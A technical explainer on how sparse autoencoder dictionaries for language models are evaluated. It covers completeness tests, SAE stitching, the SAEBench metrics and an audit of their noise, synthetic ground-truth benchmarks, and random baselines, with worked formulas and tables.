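- A chosen set of components is complete for a concept if no other component carries any part of that concept.
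- A group of components is complete for a behavior if they account for it together, with no help from outside the decomposition.

A decomposition can be complete in one sense and not in another. A dictionary with sixteen narrow latents for French may contain everything the model represents about a text being French, even though no five of them carry the whole concept. A dictionary without a latent for some rare disease can still account for nearly everything the model does on ordinary web text.

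### SAE stitching

We don't have a list of the model's features, so we can't check a dictionary for gaps directly, but we can compare it with a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues do this with SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction changes.

Suppose an activation vector contains 4 units of a "Canada" direction. If the small SAE has no latent for this direction, the missing 4 units add 4² = 16 to the squared error. Adding a latent from the larger SAE that reconstructs them reduces this error to 0. But if the small SAE already reconstructs the 4 units, the new latent brings the total to 8, and the error rises from 0 to 16. So a latent that lowers the error is novel, and one that raises it overlaps with latents the small SAE already has.

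Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues use decoder directions as a shortcut:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find its highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the smaller SAE.
2. Class the latent as novel if this similarity is below 0.7, and as a "reconstruction latent" otherwise.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time. Each keeps its own encoder, so it has the same activations as before.
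4. Link each reconstruction latent to the small SAE's latents that it resembles, and swap each linked group for its counterpart.

Leask and colleagues turned a small SAE into a large one in four stages, from 768 latents to 12,288, by adding and swapping latents. Both operations reduced the error on average. Adding latents raised L0, while swapping usually lowered it.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary with 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. Where this latent is active, squared error is higher than elsewhere by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one. Adding all 657 unmatched latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's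 original error, so roughly half of its advantage seems to come from information that the smaller one lacked.

The 657 latents without a close match are not necessarily all missing features. Even between two SAEs of the same size, about 6% of latents are unmatched, though that is far below the 43% here. A more serious problem is that a compound latent can look novel. An equal mix of n perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with each, which is 0.71 for two directions and 0.58 for three. A latent that combined three features from the small dictionary in this way would therefore fall below the threshold, even though it contained nothing new. Measuring its effect on the error would usually reveal this. The threshold also has to suit the dictionaries, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries after looking at the data.

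Stitching can show that a dictionary is missing features, but it can't prove that the dictionary is complete, because a larger dictionary with no novel latents could be missing the same features. In GPT-2, the squared error fell with every doubling of the dictionary, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304, so even the second-largest dictionary left room for improvement.

### Features too rare to affect the score

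Loss recovered is a poor test for missing features because it averages over all tokens. If a feature is present on a share p of tokens and its absence costs c nats on each of them, then

$$\text{rise in average loss} = p\,c, \qquad \text{drop in loss recovered} = \frac{p\,c}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

Suppose a decomposition misses a feature that is present on 1 token in 10,000, and this raises the loss on those tokens by 5 nats. The effect there is large, because the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 150, but the average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats. If the ablated model's loss is 8 nats higher than the intact model's, loss recovered falls by about 0.006 percentage points. About 160 such features, each on different tokens, would have to be missing to lower the score by one percentage point.

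On the tokens that have the feature, the same formula gives a score of 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. A test on relevant text would therefore reveal the gap immediately, but someone has to think of the concept first. SAEBench's sample of 3,200 sequences contains about 410,000 tokens, and we expect only about 41 to have this feature.

SAE training has the same weakness, because squared error is also an average. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, which found that a concept's frequency predicts whether an SAE learns it.

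Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known features, which ranged in frequency from about 1 in 300,000 inputs to 1 in 16. They trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20, so there was room for every feature. All four explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

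Variance explained is a poor measure of completeness in this setup. More than a third of the features occur on fewer than 1 input in 10,000, and by my calculation from the stated frequencies, they make up only about 0.15% of all feature activations. An SAE could therefore miss all of them with almost no effect on its reconstruction. SAEs can also miss features for reasons other than rarity. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

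Even a score based on known features can fail to measure completeness. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, pairs latents with true features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. Chanin used it with 16,384 features and SAEs of 4,096 latents. A dictionary of 4,096 correct directions gets a perfect score of 1, although it lacks three-quarters of the features. The benchmark's uniqueness score, the number of different features matched divided by the number of latents, detects duplicate latents but also fails to detect missing features. Measuring completeness requires averaging over the features instead of the latents.

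### Removing a whole concept

For a single concept, one can switch off the latents that are supposed to represent it and check whether any of the concept remains. Two SAEBench metrics, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), do this with simple classifiers.

SCR starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. In one of the tasks that Karvonen and colleagues built, it works as follows:

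1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. It learns to rely on gender as well as profession.
2. Train another probe to predict gender, and use it to find the latents most associated with gender.
3. Set the top latents to zero, usually 20 of them.
4. Test the original classifier on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.

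To rank the latents, the metric uses an attribution score. An appendix by Leask and colleagues gives a version of it:

$$I_j = (\bar h_j^{\,+} - \bar h_j^{\,-})\,(d_j \cdot p)$$

The first factor is the difference in mean activation that sparse probing also uses, and the second is the overlap between the latent's decoder direction and the probe's direction p. A latent therefore ranks highly only if it responds to gender and writes along the direction the probe reads.

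The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here A_base and A_abl are the biased classifier's accuracy before and after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.95, the score is 0.15 / 0.35, or 0.43.

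TPP does not need a misleading correlation. It trains one probe per class, such as dentist, attorney and architect, and finds the latents most relevant to each. Let A_j be the accuracy of the probe for class j, and A_ij its accuracy after the latents for class i have been set to zero. The score is the average damage to the intended probe minus the average damage to the others:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \text{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{ii}) - \text{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{ij})$$

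If ablating the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, the dentist latents contribute 0.28 to the score. Karvonen and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, but they treat high scores as good.

Zero ablation tests completeness more strictly than steering, because it removes a concept only if the chosen set includes every latent that carries it. Steering can succeed with just one of the sixteen French latents, but setting five of them to zero leaves eleven, which still cover 55% of French texts.

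The metrics also account for information the dictionary has lost. As in clamping, they add the SAE's reconstruction error back, so they remove only the chosen latents' contributions. If the SAE had no latents for gender, gender would remain in the vector and the SCR score would be close to 0. Without the error term, the same SAE would seem to have removed gender perfectly, because its reconstruction never contained gender.

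A low score can thus mean that the concept is spread over more latents than the test ablates, that the dictionary lacks part of it, or, for SCR, that the gender latents also carry information about profession. The classifiers stay fixed during ablation, so a high score shows only that they no longer detect the concept. A new probe might still find it in the ablated vector, so retraining the probe after ablation would be a better test of completeness. Neither metric involves running the rest of the language model, so they don't show whether the model could still use what remains. Chanin's audit also found that both metrics fail at their usual settings, so published scores should be read with caution.

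The two kinds of completeness can move in opposite directions. Karvonen and colleagues found that loss recovered generally improved as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while SCR got worse for most designs. Ablating more than 20 latents did not generally remove the decline, so it does not seem to be fully explained by 20 latents being a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect splitting and absorption. A larger dictionary misses less overall but spreads each concept over more latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which keep general latents alongside specific ones, mostly improved with size.

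### What is in the reconstruction error

The reconstruction error, x − x̂, contains whatever the dictionary lacks or represents imprecisely. Engels and colleagues studied it in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activation vectors.

They found that much of the error is predictable from the activation vector. A linear map from the activation to the error explained 15–72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and a linear probe explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

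Predictable does not mean explained. A dictionary that always outputs zero has an error equal to x, which a linear map predicts perfectly. But predictability does give a clue about what is missing. If the dictionary has no latent for a feature, that feature's whole contribution stays in the error, and a linear map can often read it off x. Missing features should therefore show up mainly in the linear part of the error. The rest is what neither the SAE nor the map can account for:

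$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx\big)$$

where R² is the share of the variance of x that the sum of the two explains.

In middle layers, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same. In some other layers, the nonlinear part also shrank a little, and it was smaller at higher L0. If the pattern in the middle layers continues, larger dictionaries would keep adding missing features but never bring the error to zero.

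To test whether the two parts differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each, using a dictionary where the parts were about equally large. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability. These differences are consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer unlearned features, but they are small. A slower, more accurate way of choosing the latent activations reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear part.

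When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's performance, and an explanation needs to account for it.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) is one of the follow-up studies that found ordinary SAE errors about as harmful as comparable random errors. It also tested end-to-end SAEs, whose errors had little effect up to a length of about 50 and a steeply increasing effect beyond that. This is consistent with end-to-end SAEs being trained on the model's output.

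Another experiment suggests that the information lost is usually modest. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved an activation vector step by step towards a target and recorded where the model's output changed fastest. On average, this happened at step 41.1 for real activations, 41.5 for their SAE reconstructions and 52.5 for random targets. The reconstructions behaved almost like real activations, though the small shift suggests that some information was lost. This average would not reveal a missing rare feature either.

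A reconstruction can improve the model's predictions while leaving out part of its behavior. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), a new SAE design gave a lower next-token loss than the original model, which corresponds to a loss recovered above 1. But with 64 active latents, its KL divergence from the original output was more than four times that of a TopK SAE. The paper attributes this to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that don't help predict the next token. A complete account of the model's behavior would have to include those parts, because removing them changes the output.

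### Completeness of a circuit

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out a particular task. A circuit can work on its own and still be incomplete, because the model may have other components that do the same job.

Let M be all of the model's components and C those in the circuit, and let F measure performance on the task with everything outside the given set ablated. The circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). The usual definition of completeness also requires that removing any part K of the circuit has the same result in both cases:

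$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K) \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

Suppose components a and b can each do the task alone, and a researcher's circuit contains only a. The circuit is faithful, since it performs as well as the whole model. But if a is removed from both, the circuit fails while the model still performs as before, using b. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and anyone who relied on it to disable the behavior would fail. Researchers can rarely check the definition in full, because even a circuit of 20 components has more than a million subsets to test.

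When a circuit's components are SAE latents, researchers often include the reconstruction error as an "error node", so that the parts still add up to the model's real activations. According to *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, this node is often among the most important contributors to the result. The circuit may then account for the behavior numerically even though much of the effect comes from an unexplained vector.

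The alternative is to leave the error out and run a replacement model. *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders and traces how their features affect one another. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* reports that such replacement models match the original output only about half the time, even on fairly simple behaviors. When the outputs do match, the replacement model can still leave part of the computation unexplained. As *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes, it keeps the attention patterns frozen, so the features do not explain why the model attended to one earlier word and not another.

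## How reliable are the metrics themselves?

When one dictionary scores 0.02 higher than another on a benchmark, it may be better or it may just have had better luck. Researchers often choose between SAE designs on differences of about this size. Chanin therefore audited the SAEBench metrics, using five requirements that a sound metric should meet:

- It gives the same dictionary nearly the same score every time.
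- It rises as a dictionary trains.
- It separates different dictionaries by more than its own random variation.
- It ranks dictionaries in the same order whatever its minor settings, such as the number of latents in a probe.
- It follows the truth where the true features are known.

The audit covers automated interpretability, RAVEL, both versions of sparse probing, and the two ablation tests, SCR and TPP. It leaves out unlearning, which needs chat models, and absorption, which detects one specific fault.

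### Scoring one dictionary five times

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same public SAE, a Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents, and changed only the random seed. In automated interpretability, for example, the seed determines which latents the judge sees. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single run of each can establish with 95% confidence is

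$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\,\sqrt{2}\; s \approx 3.93\, s$$

The √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The factor t, about 2.78, is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
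| Original sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Original sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause score only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
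| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With 50 latents, TPP could hardly distinguish this SAE from one that scored zero. At k = 1, the newer version of sparse probing can detect differences about nine times smaller than the original can, probably in large part because it averages over many more datasets.

RAVEL's final score is the average of a cause score and an isolation score. These two scores are about equally noisy, but their average is far more stable, so they must vary in opposite directions and cancel out. This makes sense because a mask that swaps more latents changes the target attribute more often but also disturbs more of the other attributes.

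The pattern was similar on three other SAEs, including one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama-3.1-8B. Most standard deviations were within a factor of about two of each other, but for SCR with 500 latents they ranged from 0.007 to 0.060. Someone who needs a precise threshold should therefore measure s on their own SAE. Repeating the evaluation also helps. By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3 s. (The paper gives 1.6 s, which leaves out the correction for having so few runs.)

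These thresholds account only for randomness in the evaluation. Two SAEs of the same design also differ because their training started from different random values, so a reliable difference between two particular SAEs doesn't by itself show that one design is better.

### Two metrics that fall during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Two used the BatchTopK design and two used the Matryoshka design, with 50 or 100 active latents. Reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's final score all improved with training.

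Scores on the two ablation tests, TPP and SCR, often got worse during training. Both fell for all four SAEs when the tests removed 50 or more latents, but TPP rose when ten or fewer were removed. At ten latents, the standard setting in the audit, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over the whole run, these declines total roughly 0.09 and 0.05, both above the threshold of 0.031. Taken at face value, these scores would mean the researcher should have stopped training early.

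A score might fall with more training because the dictionary is actually getting worse, since the training loss rewards feature absorption and mixtures of correlated features. This is possible for a metric that measures how cleanly latents separate concepts, but it would not explain why the same metric rises at one setting and falls at another. SCR also fails a separate test in which the true features are known.

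### Telling similar dictionaries apart

The four SAEs above differ a lot, so a useful metric should separate them easily. Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the typical variation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8 to 4.2 for original sparse probing, 2.6 for RAVEL's final score and 1.8 for automated interpretability. It was 1 or less for RAVEL's cause and isolation scores, so using either to choose the best SAE from one checkpoint would be close to guessing.

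Most papers compare SAEs that are much more alike. For a harder test, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed only in how many nested subsets of the dictionary each training step used. Each variant had three training runs from different random starts, which made it possible to divide the variance of each score into three parts:

$$\text{share from the variant} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

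V_variant is the variance between the variants' average scores, V_seed is the variance between training runs of the same variant, and V_checkpoint is the variance within a run. In simulations with pure noise, V_variant's share of the variance exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

Only seven of 34 measures passed this mark. Four belong to SAEBench's group of reconstruction measures: squared error, variance explained, the cosine similarity between x and x̂, and the fraction of latents that ever fire. The others were sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL's final score, with shares between 0.25 and 0.27. Automated interpretability and the measure based on the model's loss both reached 0.16. The calculation somewhat penalizes measures that improve steadily within a run, because it counts that progress as noise.

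For original sparse probing at k = 1, 71% of the variance came from the training run and 5% from the variant. A different variant scored best in each of the three random starts. The same happened for nine measures in all, including SCR and TPP at ten latents. That is about as many as we would expect if the best variant were random, since three random picks from four variants are all different 38% of the time.

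The metrics also stopped agreeing with each other. Among the four very different SAEs, the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two metrics was 0.44. Among the four similar ones it was 0.08, which is close to no agreement. Even original sparse probing at k = 1 and at k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4. (Both averages leave out metrics whose jitter was larger than the spread between SAEs.)

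With only four SAEs, individual correlations are very rough. The similar SAEs might also be about equally good, in which case even perfect metrics would have little difference to measure. They do differ in reconstruction, and ranking them by squared error gave the same order for all three random starts. Most SAEBench metrics could not detect any other differences that exist, so small published gains on these metrics are weak evidence for a new design unless they appear across several training runs.

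### SynthSAEBench: 16,384 known features

A metric can be precise and still measure the wrong thing, and checking for this requires knowing the true features. *SynthSAEBench* provides artificial activation vectors for this purpose, each a sum of known features:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i\, d_i + b$$

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, c_i is its activation, and b is a constant vector. The vectors have 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active in each.

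The benchmark is designed to imitate several difficulties of real language models. Some features are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which a specific feature can be active only if the more general one above it is. Features directly below the same general feature exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because a real SAE probably also has fewer latents than the model has features.

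Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity between latents and true features, paired one to one for the best total match:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

where w_j is the decoder direction of latent j, scaled to length 1, L is the number of latents, and N is the number of features. The other score treats each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature and averages the F1 scores. MCC therefore tests the directions, and F1 tests whether latents fire at the right times. A latent with the right direction that fires far too often keeps its MCC but loses precision, and so has a lower F1.

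Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data and scored them on artificial versions of three SAEBench metrics. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two features is. In the TPP tasks, four features from the same branch replace four professions. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real model, so Chanin could not test them this way.

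The table shows the Spearman correlation between each metric and MCC across the 35 SAEs. Probing uses k = 1, 4 and 16, and the ablation tests remove 10, 100 or 500 latents. "Common" features are the first 4,096 on the benchmark's list, which Chanin assumes are the ones the SAEs learn.

| Metric | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single common features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
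| Probing, combinations of a common and a rare feature | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores agree fairly well with the ground truth, but they saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single common features with accuracy above 0.99, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore get an almost perfect probing score even when its directions are far from correct. Combinations of features are harder to detect, so scores on them can differ more between SAEs.

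TPP with ten latents did not correlate with MCC on the features that the SAEs should have learned. At every setting, TPP's correlation with MCC was higher on rare features, which the SAEs were not expected to represent.

SCR did reasonably well when it removed ten latents but correlated negatively with MCC when it removed more. Chanin also scored a perfect dictionary, made of the first 4,096 true directions with the right activations. Even with ten latents, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, probably because a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for a feature, so removing ten also deletes nine that carry something else. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative when more latents are removed, since a better dictionary then loses more unrelated information. Chanin recommends not using SCR or TPP at all, and the falling scores during training support this advice.

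### A language model with sparse layers

Synthetic vectors contain no language. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) instead builds a small five-layer language model, trained on short children's stories, whose MLPs are sparse by construction. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but a TopK rule keeps only the eight most active on each token, so the MLP's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron.

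The neurons also seem to be meaningful units. Their automated interpretability scores averaged 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.667 for one with equally wide layers. In one example, the model completes a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to "eat". Eleven neurons alone reproduced 95% of the probability of "eat", and removing them reduced that probability to a fifth.

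This makes it possible to test decomposition methods on real text. The team trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer's MLP, each with the correct number of total latents (8,192) and active latents (eight). For every neuron, they found the most similar latent and took the cosine similarity between the two output vectors. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The SAE still reconstructed the output well, with a normalized squared error of 0.038, so good reconstruction again did not mean that it had found the right parts.

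The comparison may favor the transcoder because a transcoder with a TopK rule has almost the same form as the layer. The SAE receives only the output, a vector of 256 numbers, and must infer from it which of 8,192 neurons were active. But the transcoder also did better when its sparsity rule did not match the layer's. With four active latents instead of eight, the averages were 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the SAE.

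The experiment tests decomposition methods rather than SAEBench metrics. The next step would be to score many dictionaries for this model on SAEBench and check whether the scores rise with the cosine similarity.

### How far known truth can take us

*SynthSAEBench* presents its benchmark as a lower-bound test for SAE designs. The data fit the assumption behind SAEs exactly, because they are sums of separate directions. A design that fails on them has little chance on a real model, where that assumption may be wrong, but one that passes could still fail there, especially if some features are circles or other multidimensional shapes.

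The argument is weaker for metrics, because the artificial tasks only resemble the real ones. SCR's correlation with MCC also changed with the data. Chanin tried three variants, with features that were more common, less common or more variable in strength. At ten latents, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so some of this range is probably noise, but the range still suggests that results from one artificial dataset may not carry over to another, let alone to a language model.

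There is some evidence that the benchmark resembles real models. On both its data and SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs recover features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what remains of the vector, reconstruct well on both but recover features poorly.

Rankings can still differ when the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the same benchmark. With 20 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE matched the true features worst of four designs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.309, compared with 0.322 for BatchTopK, 0.441 for JumpReLU and 0.644 for TopK. They used their own training settings and a score that doesn't require one-to-one pairs, and either difference could have reversed the order.

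The sparse transformer is closer to a real language model, but its ground truth is less certain. We know exactly which neurons the MLP uses, but we don't know whether each neuron is an indivisible feature. The model is also tiny, and its neurons respond mostly to words, simple grammar and story conventions, so we can't use it to test how well a method finds abstract features.

### SAEs on untrained models

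Researchers can also check a metric without knowing the truth, by applying it where there should be little to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* does this with Pythia models of between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. It trains SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model before any training;
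- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept;
- a control in which each token gets a new random embedding every time it occurs, so that the input no longer identifies the words.

Fuzzing scores for 100 latents per SAE were close to chance for the control. Models with random weights often scored about as well as the trained model, especially at larger sizes, but at the smallest size they scored noticeably lower.

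The judge was not necessarily making mistakes. Many latents of the random models fired on a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", and such latents are easy to describe. Text is already sparse, because any one word is absent from most positions, and a random network can preserve this. If the input vector is Dz, where z is sparse and D holds one direction per property, then a random weight matrix W produces

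$$W(Dz) = (WD)\,z$$

The output has new directions but the same sparse z, so an SAE can still find latents for individual words. These latents are real and can be described, but they reflect the input rather than anything the model has learned.

To distinguish them from more abstract latents, the researchers measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If q_v is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on vocabulary token v, the entropy is

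$$E = -\sum_v q_v \ln q_v$$

The entropy of the tokens a latent fires on is 0 if it fires on only one token. In trained models, this entropy rose in later layers, while in random models it tended to stay lower. The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had latents with high entropy and a high fuzzing score, whereas in its random versions fuzzing scores generally fell as entropy rose. Reporting interpretability separately for latents that fire on many different tokens would therefore probably distinguish trained models from random ones much better than a single average does.

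### Dictionaries with random parts

Chanin also tested two randomized versions of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions among the latents. The other had random weights throughout, with a threshold chosen to give the same L0. These runs used fewer datasets and latents than the noise test, so the scores are comparable only within the table.

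| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and automated interpretability use only the latents' activations, so giving every latent the wrong direction doesn't change their scores. Random weights do lower the scores, but not to anywhere near 0.5. A reader who saw only the 0.745 could easily mistake it for the score of a weak but meaningful dictionary. SCR and TPP do best here. Both drop to about zero, so they can be used to identify a useless dictionary even though they rank trained ones badly.

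Korznikov and colleagues used sparse probing to test partly random dictionaries. These dictionaries are less damaged because everything except the random part trains normally. The results below are averaged over three random seeds and come from BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
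|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder directions stay near random ones | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's summary, such baselines match trained SAEs on probing and RAVEL, but the supporting figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE throughout. Across three model layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for probing at k = 1, and in 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons may have been too noisy to show a difference.

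Some of the close results are also less surprising than they look. Probing doesn't use the decoder, so a random decoder can affect it only indirectly, through what the encoder learns. A random encoder is the more relevant baseline, and it scores 0.08 lower than the trained SAE at k = 1. RAVEL does use the decoder, and fixing the decoder directions at random lowers the RAVEL score by 0.17 at one layer. At the other two layers, every version scored between about 0.48 and 0.53. Changing nothing would score 0.5, so the trained SAEs hardly worked there and were easy to match.

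The version that stays near random directions is the most successful baseline, but it isn't very random. Its decoder directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction at this limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\, r + 0.6\, u$$

where r is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose u freely, so the latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. That is a lot, considering that the "short" latent in the absorption study needed only 0.12 to influence the model's spelling. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the learned part can still reach 0.31. RAVEL then fell to 0.681 and probing at k = 1 to 0.637.

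The interpretability result is harder to dismiss. Latents that stayed near random directions scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The test used 200 latents per SAE in a single run, so a difference of 0.02 could easily be noise. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so scores do fall when the activation patterns themselves are random.

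### Easy metrics or weak dictionaries?

These baseline results could mean that the metrics are too easy, so that a good dictionary and a mostly random one both pass, or that the metrics are accurate and trained dictionaries are little better than mostly random ones. Korznikov and colleagues favor the first explanation and call their results a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs.

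There is good independent evidence that the metrics are too easy. On SynthSAEBench, dictionaries of very different quality all get nearly perfect probing scores. A simple entropy measure can detect a difference between trained and random models that does not show up in averaged fuzzing scores. Some of the gaps between trained SAEs and baselines also widen on harder tests. In probing, the best baseline trails the trained SAE by 0.03 at k = 1 but by 0.05 at k = 5, where the metric is also less noisy.

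Tests with known features support the second reading. The SAE trained on the sparse transformer did not find the right vectors even with the right size and sparsity, and three of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on artificial data missed more than 90% of the features. They also suspect that SAEs learn lazily. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached 0.80 variance explained, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. Variance explained rose only to 0.86 by the end. This shows that good reconstruction doesn't require learned directions, but the directions could still have become meaningful in the other 95% of training.

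Both readings could be partly true, and we can't determine from current scores how much each explains. As Korznikov and colleagues recommend, it is useful to train the three baselines alongside every new SAE design and look at the gap on each metric separately. For example, the BatchTopK SAE above has a probing accuracy of 0.849 at k = 5, which is 0.052 higher than that of a dictionary with random directions.

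## Why the metrics rank the same dictionaries differently

Noise explains some of the disagreement between metrics, but two metrics can rank the same pair of dictionaries in opposite orders even when every score is exact.

### Two dictionaries for colored shapes

Suppose a model's inputs are circles, squares and triangles, each in red, green or blue. The model represents each input as a color vector plus a shape vector, so a blue square is

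$$x = v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}}$$

The six vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Dictionary A has six latents, one for each color and one for each shape. Dictionary B has nine, one for each color-shape pair, such as "blue square". Both reconstruct every input perfectly, so loss recovered is 1 for both. One or two words are enough to describe any latent in either dictionary.

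| Test | Dictionary A | Dictionary B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Perfect | Perfect | Tie |
| Description of a latent | "Blue" | "Blue square" | Tie |
| L0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| One-latent probe for "blue" | 100% | 67% | A |
| One-latent probe for "blue square" | 87.5% | 100% | B |
| Adding one latent to change only the color | Works | Also alters the shape | A |
| Dividing a latent into simpler ones | Not possible | Possible | A |

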